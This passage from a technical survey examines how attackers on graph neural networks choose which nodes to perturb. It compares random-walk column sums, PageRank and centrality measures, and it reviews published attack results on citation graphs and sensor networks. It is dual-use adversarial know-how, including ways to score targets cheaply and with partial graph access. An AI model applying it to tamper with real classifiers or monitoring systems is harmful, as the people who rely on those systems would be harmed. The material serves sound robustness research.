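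Michalak and colleagues illustrate the measure with two nodes that have five neighbours each. The first is the only link to two of its neighbours, while other nodes can reach every neighbour of the second. The Shapley value ranks the first node higher, although both have the same degree. The centre c and the root h differ in the same way. c is the only link to its leaves, whereas each child of h is also linked to three leaves.

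The score averages over groups of every size, up to nearly the whole graph, so the highest-scoring nodes may not cover the most nodes for a given budget. An attacker who alters 1% of the nodes only cares about small groups. If each of the other nodes is in the group with probability 1%, c adds 4.92 covered nodes on average and h adds 4.80, which is nearly the same. If the probability is 50%, c adds 2.06 and h adds 0.31. Most of the gap between their scores of 2.20 and 1.00 therefore comes from groups far larger than any the attacker could alter.

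### The effect of a degree cap

Without a cap, the first factor in the formula usually determines the ranking. A hub with 40 leaves has degree 41 and scores 20.0 for L = 1, nine times as much as c. The cap excludes such nodes. If a node has at least one neighbour, every node in its component has degree 2 or more, so the expected value of 1/degree is at most 1/2 and the score is at most d_i/2. Under a cap of m, no connected candidate can score above m/2 for any L.

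To approach this limit, a node must have a degree at or just below the cap and be surrounded by poorly connected nodes. For L = 1, the best arrangement at a given degree is a star, like the one around c, which scores 2.20 against a limit of 2.5. The cap therefore leaves star-like local centres at the top of the ranking. Such a node might be a moderately cited document in a citation graph whose citing documents have few other links, or an account in a social network whose contacts have hardly any other connections.

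The hubs remain in the graph and in M, so they still affect the scores of neighbouring candidates. Removing a hub from the list does not transfer its score to its neighbours. For L = 1, each leaf of the hub with 40 leaves scores only 0.52, because the weight from the hub to each leaf is 1/41.

With longer walks, being near hubs can raise a candidate's score instead. Take a candidate of degree 5 whose four neighbours are hubs of degree 50, each with 48 leaves. For L = 1 it scores 0.28, far below even a leaf in the example graph. For L = 2 it scores 1.99, more than c. The candidate's influence on each of the hubs' 192 leaves is only 0.01, but together these leaves account for nearly all of its score. The root h is a milder case of the same arrangement. A node with a high score under a cap may therefore be the centre of a small cluster or, when L is 2 or more, a node of modest degree next to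 several hubs.

### The version for symmetric weights

With Kipf and Welling's symmetric weights, the influence of i on j is √(d_j/d_i) × [M^L]_ji. Applying the reversibility identity to its sum over j gives

symmetric score of i = √d_i × (sum over j of [M^L]_ij / √d_j)

This has the same form as before, with square roots in place of the degrees. The matrix of weights is now symmetric, so its row sums equal its column sums. These sums are no longer all 1.

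The square roots bring the scores closer together. For L = 1, c falls from 2.20 to 1.46 and n from 1.90 to 1.35, while h stays at 1.00 and the leaves rise from 0.70 to 0.82. For L = 2, the scores are 1.33 for c, 1.28 for h and 1.24 for n. The order is the same as under the plain average for both lengths. The order of c, h and n has to match because the example graph contains only two degrees, so both versions rank nodes of degree 5 by the chance that a walk ends at a leaf.

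Where degrees vary more, the order can change even between nodes of equal degree. Under the plain average, a neighbour of degree 2 adds 25 times as much to the one-step score as a neighbour of degree 50. Under symmetric weights it adds only five times as much. Here are two nodes of degree 5 with different neighbours:

| | Degrees of the four neighbours | Plain score, L = 1 | Symmetric score, L = 1 |
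|---|---|---|---|
| Node A | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| Node B | 2, 2, 50, 50 | 1.24 | 0.96 |

B has the higher plain score because of its two poorly connected neighbours, and A has the higher symmetric score because of its four moderately connected ones. A degree cap does not prevent this kind of reversal, since A and B are equally far below it. Ma and colleagues define their score with M, so if the model under attack uses symmetric weights, some of the selected nodes may not be the most influential under the theory. An attacker who knows which weights the model uses can compute the matching score.

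### Computing the scores

There is no need to calculate M^L. Start by giving every node the value 1, then repeat the following update L times:

new value of i = sum over i and its neighbours j of (old value of j) / d_j

Each round multiplies a vector by the transpose of M, and after L rounds the value at node i is RWCS_L(i). Lovász uses the same update to move a walker's probability distribution forward by one step. In a star with four leaves, the first round gives 2.20 at the centre and 0.70 at each leaf, and the second gives 2.20/5 + 4 × 0.70/2 = 1.84 at the centre. For symmetric weights, the attacker divides by √(d_i d_j) instead of d_j.

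M has one nonzero entry per node and two per edge, so a round takes about N + 2E multiplications for N nodes and E edges. That comes to 13,264 for Cora, 12,431 for Citeseer and 108,365 for Pubmed. A laptop can run four rounds on Pubmed, fewer than half a million multiplications, in a fraction of a second. A full table of pairwise influences for Pubmed would have 389 million cells. The attacker applies the degree cap only when picking the r highest scores, because the hubs must be present during the walk.

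Michalak and colleagues also compute their one-step measure exactly in time proportional to N + E. Earlier work had estimated the measure by sampling random orders. On the power grid of the western United States, the exact method was about 1,600 times faster than sampling with a 10% error margin.

An attacker who can see only part of the network can still score individual candidates. In the reversed formula, the score of node i depends only on the connections of nodes up to L − 1 edges away and the degrees of nodes exactly L edges away. If that neighbourhood is too large to map, the attacker can estimate the score by simulating L-step random walks from i, averaging 1/degree over the nodes where they end, and multiplying by d_i.

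## PageRank, restart and the stationary distribution

Google created PageRank to rank web pages by their links. In 2020 Ma and colleagues described the random-walk column sum (RWCS) as similar to PageRank, except that PageRank uses the stationary matrix of a random walk with restart. That exception covers two differences. RWCS stops after L steps, whereas a stationary distribution describes a walk that goes on forever. PageRank's walk also restarts, meaning that the walker sometimes jumps to a random node instead of following an edge. Lengthening the walk without adding restarts turns the column sum into a rescaled degree rather than into PageRank.

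### The update rule

Gleich (2014), in *PageRank beyond the Web*, derives the score from a web surfer who tosses a coin at every page. On heads, the surfer clicks a random link. On tails, the surfer jumps to a page chosen without regard to the current one. The continuation probability α is the chance of heads, and 1 − α is the restart probability. In 2021 Ma and colleagues computed PageRank by repeating this update until the scores settled:

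PR(i) = (1 − α)/N + α × (sum over i and its neighbours j of PR(j)/d_j)

They set α to 0.85, which was also Brin and Page's original choice. The PageRank scores of all N nodes sum to 1. Multiplying them by N gives an average of 1, the same as for column sums:

N·PR(i) = (1 − α) + α × (sum over i and its neighbours j of N·PR(j)/d_j)

The sum on the right is the update that produces the column sums. PageRank adds one operation to each round, which is to mix the result with the constant 1 in the proportions 85% to 15%. For a star with four leaves, the settled scores satisfy two equations:

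- centre = 0.15 + 0.17 × centre + 1.7 × leaf
- leaf = 0.15 + 0.17 × centre + 0.425 × leaf

The solution is 1.81 for the centre and 0.80 for each leaf.

### An average over walk lengths

Replacing N·PR(j) on the right-hand side by its own formula gives

N·PR(i) = (1 − α) × (1 + α × RWCS_1(i)) + a remainder

The remainder is α² times the result of two rounds of the column-sum update applied to N·PR. Each further substitution adds a term for the next walk length and multiplies the remainder's total by α, so the remainder vanishes. The result is

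N·PR(i) = (1 − α) × (sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of α^t × RWCS_t(i))

where RWCS_0(i) is 1 for every node. PageRank is thus a weighted average of the column sums for all walk lengths.

The same result follows from considering where the surfer is at a late time. The last jump was t steps ago with probability (1 − α)α^t, and since then the surfer has taken an ordinary t-step walk from a random node. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2018), in *Damping Effect on PageRank Distribution*, give the corresponding series for any distribution of restart nodes.

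The average walk length in PageRank is α/(1 − α), or 5.7 steps for α = 0.85. Lengths 0 to 4 have 56% of the weight. The median length is 4, which is also the L that Ma and colleagues used for RWCS, although length 4 alone has only 8% of the weight. This overlap is one reason to expect PageRank and RWCS to choose similar nodes, and they performed almost identically in the attack experiments.

The table builds up the score of h, the root of the 17-node tree in the example graph.

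| Walk length | Weight | Column sum of h | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 | 1.00 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 1.00 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 0.108 | 1.72 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 0.092 | 1.65 | 0.152 |
| 4 | 0.078 | 1.74 | 0.136 |
| 5 or more | 0.444 | about 1.73 | 0.769 |
| Total | 1 | | 1.52 |

The total is low because walks of length 0 and 1 carry 28% of the weight but are too short to connect h with the tree's leaves.

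Gleich describes a general family of scores that assign a weight to each walk length, including versions with finitely many nonzero weights. RWCS is the member that puts all its weight on length L. Another member, due to Chung, uses Poisson weights, which cluster around their mean. With the same mean of 5.7 steps, lengths 0 and 1 carry only 2% of the weight and h scores 1.71, so the score depends on the spread of the walk lengths as well as their average.

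### The limit without restart

If the walk never restarts, the walker's chance of being at node j in a connected undirected graph with self-loops approaches d_j/D as L grows without bound, where D is the sum of all the degrees. This distribution is stationary because, once it holds, each neighbour j sends node i a probability of (d_j/D) × (1/d_j) = 1/D at the next step, and node i receives d_i such contributions, counting its own, for a total of d_i/D.

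The reversed formula for the column sum is d_i times the expected value of 1/degree at the end of a walk from i. In the limit, this expected value is the sum of (d_j/D) × (1/d_j) over all nodes, which is N/D. Hence

RWCS_∞(i) = d_i × N/D

If the graph is disconnected, the walker never leaves its starting component, so N and D become that component's node count and total degree. The limit is therefore a node's degree divided by the mean degree in its component. In the example graph, nodes c, h and n all have degree 5, but c scores higher because its component has a lower mean degree. Node c is in a star with five nodes and a total degree of 13, so it scores 5 × 5/13 = 1.92. Nodes h and n are in a tree with 17 nodes and a total degree of 49, so each scores 5 × 17/49 = 1.73.

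This correction applies to some of the benchmark graphs. *Predict then Propagate* (Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018) used only the largest connected component of each graph. Pubmed's largest component contains all 19,717 of its nodes, so each node's limit is its degree divided by 5.5, and the limits rank the nodes exactly by degree. Citeseer's largest component has 2,110 nodes, but Ma and colleagues' experiments used the full graph of 3,327, in which two nodes of equal degree can have different limits.

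A four-step walk may still be far from this limit on a real graph. Klicpera and colleagues report that the average shortest path has 6.3 edges in Pubmed and 9.3 in Citeseer's largest component, so a four-step walk cannot connect most pairs of nodes.

Let G be the transition matrix of the walk with restart, whose entry (j, i) is αM_ji + (1 − α)/N. As the power of G increases, every row approaches the list of PageRank scores, so the sum of column i approaches N·PR(i). The remark by Ma and colleagues in 2020 is correct if their stationary matrix is this limit. But they write this matrix as M^∞, and the limit of the powers of M gives the degree-based score. Liu and colleagues also point out that the PageRank distribution is not the stationary distribution of the network's own transition matrix.

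### The variants compared

The table gives the scores of the three nodes of degree 5 under each combination of length and restart. The version with at most four steps starts every node at 1 and applies the PageRank update four times, so walks of length 4 also receive the weight that full PageRank gives to longer walks.

| Score | Restart | Walk length | c | n | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWCS, L = 3 | No | Exactly 3 | 1.95 | 1.77 | 1.65 |
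| RWCS, L = 4 | No | Exactly 4 | 1.92 | 1.72 | 1.74 |
| Limit of RWCS | No | Infinite | 1.92 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| PageRank after four updates, α = 0.85 | Yes | At most 4 | 1.81 | 1.63 | 1.52 |
| PageRank, α = 0.85 | Yes | Any, averaging 5.7 | 1.81 | 1.64 | 1.52 |

The star centre c always scores highest, but the order of h and n varies. RWCS puts h ahead for L = 4 and n ahead for L = 3, and they tie in the limit of large L. PageRank puts n ahead for every α between 0 and 1. Its update makes h's score a weighted average of 1, its own score and the scores of its four children. Since the children score above 1, h's score must lie between 1 and theirs.

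The reversed formula also works for PageRank:

N·PR(i) = d_i × (expected value of 1/degree where a walk from i stops)

Here the walk stops before each step with probability 1 − α. For α = 0.85, a walk that starts at c stops at a leaf with probability 54%, compared with 42% from n and 35% from h, which is why c ranks first, n second and h third.

### How close PageRank is to degree

PageRank on an undirected graph usually tracks degree closely. In *Spectral centrality measures in complex networks* (2008), Perra and Fortunato found that the two are approximately proportional on many graphs, whatever the restart probability. Grolmusz proved in *A Note on the PageRank of Undirected Graphs* (2012) that ordinary PageRank is exactly proportional to degree only when every node has the same degree. All the scores are then equal, so they can't help in choosing targets.

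Grolmusz also showed that the total absolute difference between PageRank and the degree-based distribution is between B × (1 − α)/(1 + α) and B, where B is the total absolute difference between the degree-based distribution and a uniform one. For the tree in the example graph and α = 0.85, these bounds are 0.035 and 0.43, and the actual difference is 0.072.

Small departures from proportionality to degree matter more under a degree cap. Across a whole graph, the difference between hubs and leaves dominates any comparison of the scores with degree. Under a cap, the attacker chooses among nodes at or just below it, many of which tie on degree, and only these departures can separate them. Gleich describes a similar use of PageRank in chemistry, where the scores of water molecules in a hydrogen-bond network correlate strongly with degree, and the exceptions identify unusual molecules.

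### Personalized PageRank

Ordinary PageRank restarts at a random node. Personalized PageRank always restarts at the same node j, and its score for i is the long-run share of time that the walker spends at i. Writing this share as Π_ji gives a matrix with one row for each restart node:

Π = (1 − α) × (sum over t of α^t M^t) = (1 − α)(I − αM)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Each row sums to 1. Averaging the rows is equivalent to choosing the restart node at random, so column i of Π sums to N·PR(i). *Personalized PageRank Estimation in Undirected Graphs* (2026) states the same relation, with PageRank as the average of the personalized scores over all starting nodes.

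In the star with four leaves, a walker spends 0.458 of its time at the centre if it restarts there, and 0.339 if it restarts at a leaf. The centre's column sum is 0.458 + 4 × 0.339 = 1.81, which matches the earlier solution.

Π and the limit of G's powers have the same column sums, but the rows of the limit are all identical, so it can't show which nodes node i influences. In Π, entry (j, i) is zero if i and j are in different components and tends to be small if they are far apart. An attacker who wants to know whether two candidates influence the same nodes therefore needs Π or M^L.

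The restart distribution also determines how much each node's errors count. Restarting uniformly over the whole graph weights all nodes equally. If the attacker cares only about a particular group of nodes, restarting uniformly within that group scores each candidate by its average influence on the group's members.

### Models that propagate with restart

For a GCN with L layers, the theory calls for walks of exactly L steps, so PageRank is only a substitute for RWCS_L. Klicpera and colleagues designed a model for which a walk with restart is the right one. Personalized propagation of neural predictions (PPNP) first applies an ordinary neural network f to each node's features separately, which gives that node a preliminary score for each class. It then averages these scores over the graph using personalized PageRank. With plain averaging weights, the logits at node j are

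H_j = sum over all nodes i of Π_ji × f(X_i)

The restart keeps each node's prediction dependent on its surroundings. Without it, every row of M^t in a connected graph approaches the same distribution, so all nodes receive the same average and the model cannot distinguish between them. In experiments by Klicpera and colleagues, accuracy collapsed as they added propagation steps without restart, but rose and then levelled off with a restart probability of 0.1. The no-restart limit of the column sum therefore describes a model that cannot usefully classify nodes.

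For an attack on PPNP, the connection with the column sums of Π is tighter than the one between a GCN and RWCS. If the attacker adds ε to the features of every node in S, the logits at j change by exactly

sum over i in S of Π_ji × (f(X_i + ε) − f(X_i))

This holds for a perturbation of any size because the propagation is linear. It contains no ReLUs, so there is no need to assume that all paths through the graph are equally active. The remaining assumption is that ε changes the output of f by about the same amount at every candidate. ReLUs inside f can make these changes unequal because the same ε may activate them for one document and not for another. If the changes are equal, a candidate's total effect on the logits is proportional to its column sum in Π, which is N·PR(i).

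Computing all of Π takes a lot of computation, so Klicpera and colleagues also introduced an approximate version, APPNP, which repeats the restart update K times. They used K = 10, with a restart probability of 0.1 for the citation graphs and 0.2 for a graph of co-authors. In the notation used here, 0.1 corresponds to α = 0.9, which would give an average of nine steps without the limit on K. Stopping after ten updates moves the weight of all longer walks to length 10, which then has 35% of the total, and reduces the average to 5.9 steps. A node more than ten edges away has no influence. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) notes that the propagation steps contain no learned parameters, so an attacker who knows the restart probability, K and the averaging weights can calculate the influence matrix exactly from the graph.

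The column sums also depend on the averaging weights. By default, PPNP and APPNP use Kipf and Welling's symmetric weights. With a restart probability of 0.1, these give column sums in the example graph of 1.33 for c, 1.26 for n and 1.23 for h. Plain averaging gives 1.85, 1.67 and 1.59. The order is the same, but ordinary PageRank corresponds only to plain averaging. Klicpera and colleagues note that other weights can replace the symmetric ones. If the weights divide by the degree of the sending node rather than the receiving node, every column of the influence matrix sums to exactly 1, so the column sum cannot rank the candidates.

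This match between PageRank and PPNP is theoretical. Ma and colleagues did not include PPNP or APPNP in their 2021 attack experiments, so their results do not show whether PageRank has an advantage against such models.

### Choosing α

As α approaches 0, all scores approach 1, but they still differ slightly between nodes. The largest term that differs is α(1 − α) × RWCS_1(i), so for very small α PageRank ranks nodes by their one-step column sums. As α approaches 1, the scores approach the no-restart limit. Varying α between these extremes is therefore not equivalent to choosing a particular L.

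The candidate of degree 5 with four hubs as neighbours shows the effect of α. Its one-step column sum is 0.28. With α = 0.1 it scores 0.94, slightly below the 0.97 of a leaf in one of the stars. With α = 0.85 it scores 1.41, well above the leaf's 0.80. That is still below c's 1.81, although the candidate scored higher than c under RWCS for L = 2, because PageRank's average includes the shortest walks. *PageRank and rank-reversal dependence on the damping factor* (2012) studies similar reversals in directed networks.

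According to *Marginalizing over the PageRank Damping Factor* (2014), there is no definitive way to choose α, and one alternative is to average over its values. Gleich describes an average that gives walks of length t a weight of 1/(t + 1) − 1/(t + 2), so half the weight falls on length 0, where all nodes score the same. An attacker can choose α better if the model itself uses restarts, because α should match the model. Klicpera and colleagues found that restart probabilities between 0.05 and 0.2 usually gave the best accuracy, which corresponds to α between 0.8 and 0.95, a range that includes the conventional 0.85.

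PageRank scores also take longer to compute when α is larger. Gleich shows that after k updates, starting from the restart distribution, the total error in the scores is at most 2α^k. For α = 0.85, 90 updates guarantee an error below one millionth, whereas RWCS with L = 4 uses four updates. The 90 updates require only about ten million multiplications on Pubmed.

### Self-loops and directed edges

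Ordinary PageRank has no self-loops, as Klicpera and colleagues point out, so standard software may give different scores from the update Ma and colleagues use. Without self-loops and with α = 0.85, c scores 2.38, n scores 2.03 and h scores 1.88. The order is unchanged, but the scores are more spread out.

Self-loops have a larger effect on walks without restart. If a star has no self-loops, the walker alternates between the centre and the leaves. With four leaves, the centre's column sum is 4 for every odd L and 1 for every even L, so it has no limit. In a connected undirected graph, a single self-loop anywhere makes the powers of the transition matrix converge. PageRank exists in either case, because random restarts break the alternation.

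On a directed graph, the walk is generally not reversible, and its limiting distribution need not be proportional to degree. Suppose each document in the chain of four cites the one before it, and the model averages each document's features only with those of the document it cites. A walker starting at document 4 moves towards document 1 and stays there, because document 1 cites nothing.

| Score | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 |
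|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWCS, L = 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Limit of RWCS | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PageRank, α = 0.85 | 2.69 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

The limit gives document 2 no influence, although a two-layer model would use its features for three of the four predictions. This problem disappears if every node can reach every other along directed edges. *Fixed points of Personalized PageRank centrality* (2025) shows that such a graph has a unique stationary distribution, and that PageRank equals this distribution for every α if the walk also restarts from it. Citation graphs are rarely connected this way because documents mostly cite older ones.

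With a high restart probability, PageRank on a directed graph depends mainly on direct links. *Random Walks on Directed Networks* (Fortunato and Flammini, 2007) shows that in this case, if all nodes have the same number of outgoing links, the distribution of PageRank follows from the distribution of incoming links. This is because every incoming link adds the same amount to a node's one-step column sum.

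The walker must also move from the node receiving information to the node supplying it. If edges point from the influencer to the influenced, the score to use is reverse PageRank, which follows every edge backwards. Gleich cites studies of blogs and of the social network LiveJournal in which reverse PageRank identified influential nodes better than counting outgoing links did.

### Conflicting notation

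Papers use the same symbols for opposite probabilities, and a value copied from one can be wrong in another.

| Source | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Gleich, Liu and colleagues | α | Continuation probability |
| Klicpera and colleagues | α | Restart probability |
| *Personalized PageRank Estimation in Undirected Graphs* | α | Probability of stopping at each step |
| Grolmusz | c | Continuation probability |
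| Perra and Fortunato, Fortunato and Flammini | q | Restart probability |

The terminology is as inconsistent as the notation. Gleich calls α the "teleportation parameter", although it is the probability of not teleporting. Perra and Fortunato use "damping factor" for the restart probability, while most other authors use it for the continuation probability. Klicpera and colleagues write the original PageRank equation without a restart term, so the solution they call global PageRank is the stationary distribution of a walk without restart.

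If an attacker enters 0.85 in software that expects a restart probability, the average walk has only 0.18 steps, and walks of length 0 get 85% of the weight. The scores in the example graph shrink to 1.17 for c, 1.13 for n and 1.02 for h. Their order is still correct, so the mistake would be easy to miss.

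## Degree, betweenness and eigenvector centrality as target scores

Degree, betweenness and eigenvector centrality are common measures from network science. Each fits a different account of how harm spreads, and none of these accounts quite matches a GCN.

### What each score counts

Degree is the number of a node's neighbours, plus one for the node itself. Using it to choose targets means assuming that an attack on a node harms all its direct neighbours equally and no nodes beyond them.

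Betweenness counts the shortest paths that run through a node:

betweenness of i = sum over all pairs s, t (neither of them i) of (shortest paths from s to t through i) / (all shortest paths from s to t)

If four nodes form a square, two shortest paths connect each pair of opposite corners, so each of the other two corners gets 1/2 for that pair. Using betweenness to choose targets assumes that something travels between every pair of nodes by a shortest path and that a node does harm by interfering with what passes through it.

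Eigenvector centrality gives a node a high score if its neighbours have high scores:

c_i = (1/κ) × (sum of c_j over i and its neighbours)

Here κ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every edge and every self-loop. The computation starts every node at 1, repeatedly replaces each value with the sum of the node's own value and its neighbours' values, and rescales to keep the values bounded. This is the column-sum update without the division by d_j. Without rescaling, the value at node i after L rounds is the number of L-step walks that end there. One round gives the degree, and the rescaled values approach eigenvector centrality as the rounds continue. Choosing targets by eigenvector centrality therefore means assuming that harm passes along every edge at full strength, for an unlimited number of steps.

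The table shows the three scores for the example graph of two stars and a tree, with eigenvector centrality scaled so that the highest score is 1.

| Score | Star centre c | Child n | Root h | Leaf of a star | Leaf of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Betweenness | 6 | 42 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 0 | 0.66 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| RWCS, L = 2 | 1.84 | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

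The column sum ranks c first. Betweenness ranks it far below h and n, and eigenvector centrality gives it nothing.

Betweenness favours h because every path between two branches of the tree runs through it. Of the 96 pairs of nodes in different branches, only the six pairs of children are within two edges of each other. In a two-layer GNN, the nodes in the other 90 pairs exchange no information.

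c scores zero because the walks are allowed to run forever. Walk counts grow by a factor of about 3.65 per step in the tree and 3 in a star, so the stars' share of all walks shrinks towards zero. An attacker choosing six nodes by this score would take h, its four children and then a leaf of the tree, but neither star centre. After two steps, the walk counts are still 13 for c, 16 for n and 25 for h, so c would still have influence in a two-layer model, even one that adds up its inputs.

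The scores also differ in how much computation they require. A standard algorithm for betweenness takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of edges, which is about 870 million steps for Pubmed. It also requires the whole graph, while the column sum requires only the part of the graph around a node.

### Why dividing by degree matters

Suppose a graph has two separate parts. One is a clique of six nodes, all linked to each other, and the other is a star with a centre and five leaves. Counting self-loops, a clique member and the star's centre both have degree 6. The attacker adds 1 to a feature of one of these two nodes. For simplicity, this example leaves out the weights and ReLU.

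| | Clique member | Star centre |
|---|---|---|
| Total change after two layers that add | 36 | 16 |
| Total change after two layers that average | 1.00 | 2.11 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 1 | 0 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 10 |

If each layer sums its inputs, the total change in the clique grows sixfold with each layer, because all six nodes receive the full change. If each layer averages its inputs, each clique member gives the altered node a weight of 1/6, so the total change across the six nodes is 1, and adding layers never raises it. A leaf of the star averages over only two nodes, so it takes on half of the centre's change.

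Densely connected groups of nodes amplify a change when the network adds neighbors' features and dilute it when the network averages them. Eigenvector centrality describes how a change spreads in the adding case, and the column sum that Ma and colleagues computed from M describes the averaging case.

### Removing a node and altering its features

Choosing targets by centrality comes from work on breaking networks apart. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, removed nodes from model networks and from maps of the internet and the World Wide Web. Networks with a few large hubs stayed largely connected when nodes were removed at random, but fragmented quickly when the best-connected nodes were removed first. Holme, Kim and colleagues (2002), in *Attack vulnerability of complex networks*, compared removal by degree with removal by betweenness.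 They also found that recalculating the scores after each removal often did more damage than computing them once at the start.

In these studies, the harm is the loss of connections, which lengthens paths or shrinks the largest connected component. An attacker who alters features leaves every connection in place. The attack adds a perturbation but doesn't change what flows between other nodes.

A leaf of the tree shows the difference between removing h and altering it. In a two-layer model, 35% of the leaf's output comes from its own features, 35% from its parent's, and 10% each from those of h and the two neighbouring leaves. If h is removed, the shares become 37.5%, 37.5% and 12.5% for each neighbouring leaf. Removal can take away at most what h contributed, so the prediction rests on nearly the same information and may well stay correct. If the attacker instead alters h, its share stays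 at 10%, but the attacker controls what it contains. Adding 10 to a feature of h shifts the leaf's average by 1, and a larger alteration shifts it further.

Betweenness can be a very poor target score for this reason. Suppose a single node b connects two communities of 1,000 nodes each, and its two neighbours have degree 50. Every path between the million pairs of nodes in different communities passes through b, so removing it would split the graph in half. Yet its one-step column sum is 1/3 + 2/50 = 0.37, well below the average of 1. Any realistic degree cap would also allow b as a target, since its degree is only 3, counting its self-loop.

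Real graphs are rarely so extreme, and a score can pick good targets for reasons unrelated to its original purpose. In the 2021 tests by Ma and colleagues, attacking nodes chosen by degree or betweenness lowered accuracy more than attacking those chosen by PageRank or the plain column sum in every setting. Total influence on the outputs therefore cannot be the only thing that makes a node a good target.

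### Choosing sensors to tamper with

The most direct recent comparison of centralities comes from industrial monitoring. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) studies detectors that predict each sensor's next reading from recent readings across the network and raise an alarm when the prediction error is large. Its attack, BETA, targets one sensor that the attacker cannot tamper with directly. It tampers with up to B other sensors to hide a real anomaly at the target or cause a false alarm there.

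The attacker knows the graph and queries the detector to train a substitute model. An explanation tool then identifies the edges that matter most for the substitute's output at the target. If these edges involve more than B sensors, BETA keeps the B sensors with the highest eigenvector centrality. It then uses the substitute's gradients to adjust the selected sensors' readings by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

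Xaviar and Ardakanian tried six measures for the pruning step on a network of 41 air-quality sensors in Fresno, California. The table gives the share of decisions about the target that were correct under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Without an attack, the share was 0.857.

| Measure used for pruning | B = 3 | B = 4 | B = 5 | B = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.303 | 0.301 | 0.263 | 0.201 |
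| Degree | 0.396 | 0.304 | 0.284 | 0.240 |
| Betweenness | 0.363 | 0.324 | 0.301 | 0.252 |
| Closeness (short distances to all other nodes) | 0.347 | 0.313 | 0.276 | 0.250 |
| Clustering coefficient (links among a node's neighbours) | 0.400 | 0.341 | 0.301 | 0.217 |
| Average degree of the neighbours | 0.364 | 0.368 | 0.270 | 0.205 |

Eigenvector centrality has the lowest number in every column, but except at B = 3 it leads the next-best measure by less than 0.01. The comparison has no error bars, and other results in the same paper suggest that the noise is larger than that. For what appears to be the same attack on the same data, the value at B = 5 is 0.303 in the main results but 0.263 in the centrality comparison. At B = 6 the values are 0.254 and 0.201. The 0.201 is even lower than the 0.230 that Xaviar and Ardakanian report for tampering with every sensor except the target, a figure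 they treat as a bound on what the attack can achieve.

Centrality also had little influence on which sensors were chosen. The usual setting keeps B − 1 edges. At B = 3 that is two edges, which touch at most four sensors, so the pruning step drops at most one sensor. When Xaviar and Ardakanian skipped the explanation tool and chose sensors by eigenvector centrality alone, the attack was clearly weaker, leaving 0.446 of decisions correct at B = 3 and 0.373 at B = 6.

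Those weaker figures are arguably better evidence for eigenvector centrality than the table is. With the readings adjusted in the same way, a selection rule borrowed from Nettack, a well-known earlier attack, left 0.614 of decisions correct at B = 5. Eigenvector centrality left fewer correct with only three sensors, and the gap is too large to explain by noise between experiments.

The paper's explanation for the success is less convincing. Xaviar and Ardakanian argue that in a linear GNN with L layers, features spread according to the L-th power of the adjacency matrix, and that eigenvector centrality is the main component of this power. But they describe the detector in this test as having a single attention layer, which takes a weighted average with learned weights. Eigenvector centrality reflects long walks through the graph, which matter little with only one layer. The weights for each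 sensor also sum to 1, so the layer normalizes by total weight, unlike the plain adjacency matrix.

In this graph, the division might not affect the ranking. The detector links each sensor to a fixed number of the sensors most similar to it. If the learned weights were roughly equal, the divisor would be the same for every sensor, and walk counts and column sums for the same walk length would rank the sensors identically. The test therefore supports choosing well-connected sensors, but it cannot show that leaving out the division is harmless on a citation graph, where degrees vary widely.

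### Connecting injected nodes

Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, found eigenvector centrality almost useless on citation graphs, but they used it for a different purpose, to set edge weights. Their attacker cannot alter existing nodes but adds new ones, whose features are all zero by default, and links them to the existing nodes by weighted edges. Their own method queries the model once and uses its outputs to decide how much weight each existing node gets. For comparison, they also set the weights at random or in proportion to degree, betweenness or eigenvector centrality.

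The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a linear version of the GCN lost with each choice when the attacker added one new node for every ten existing ones.

| Edge weights from | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 58.7 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Random numbers | 56.4 | 23.9 | 38.5 |
| Degree | 55.5 | 11.1 | 43.0 |
| Betweenness | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

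A likely reason is that the budget limits the sum of the squared edge weights, and eigenvector centrality concentrates nearly all of it in one well-connected region. In the example graph, the ten nodes of the two stars would get no weight. Betweenness has a similar problem because every leaf scores zero, while random weights and degrees spread the budget across the whole graph.

Results on other data partly fit this explanation. The molecules in the FreeSolv dataset have fewer than nine atoms on average, which leaves little room for the weight to concentrate. Eigenvector centrality did the most damage of the five methods there, raising the model's error from 1.11 to 2.36. On traffic networks, eigenvector centrality beat random weights with 325 sensors but did far worse with 228 and 1,026 sensors, so size alone does not explain the results.

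These failures are weak evidence about which nodes an attacker should alter. A high score here means that a node receives more from the injected nodes, whereas a target score should measure how much a node sends out. Injection also changes the matrix that propagates information between nodes.

Another of Kohli and Sikdar's experiments tests the effect of dividing by degree more directly. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) normally adds its neighbours' features, while GraphSAGE averages them. The attack added one new node for every 20 existing ones and used weights derived from the model's outputs. GIN lost 51.7 points on Cora under this attack, but only 4.7 points when they made it average instead. Making GraphSAGE add raised its loss from 3.1 to 49.3 points. Whether a model added or averaged therefore mattered far more than which of the two models it was.

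Averaging did not protect GraphSAGE when the injected nodes had random positive features instead of zeros, and its loss rose to 54.5 points. Averaging reduces each node's influence, but an attacker who can choose the features can compensate with large values.

### Placing adversaries in federated learning

In decentralized federated learning, devices train a shared model without a central server. Each device trains on its own data and repeatedly averages its model with its neighbours' models. Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues studied where in the network malicious devices do the most damage in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025). The models are not GNNs, but harm again spreads by averaging over a graph.

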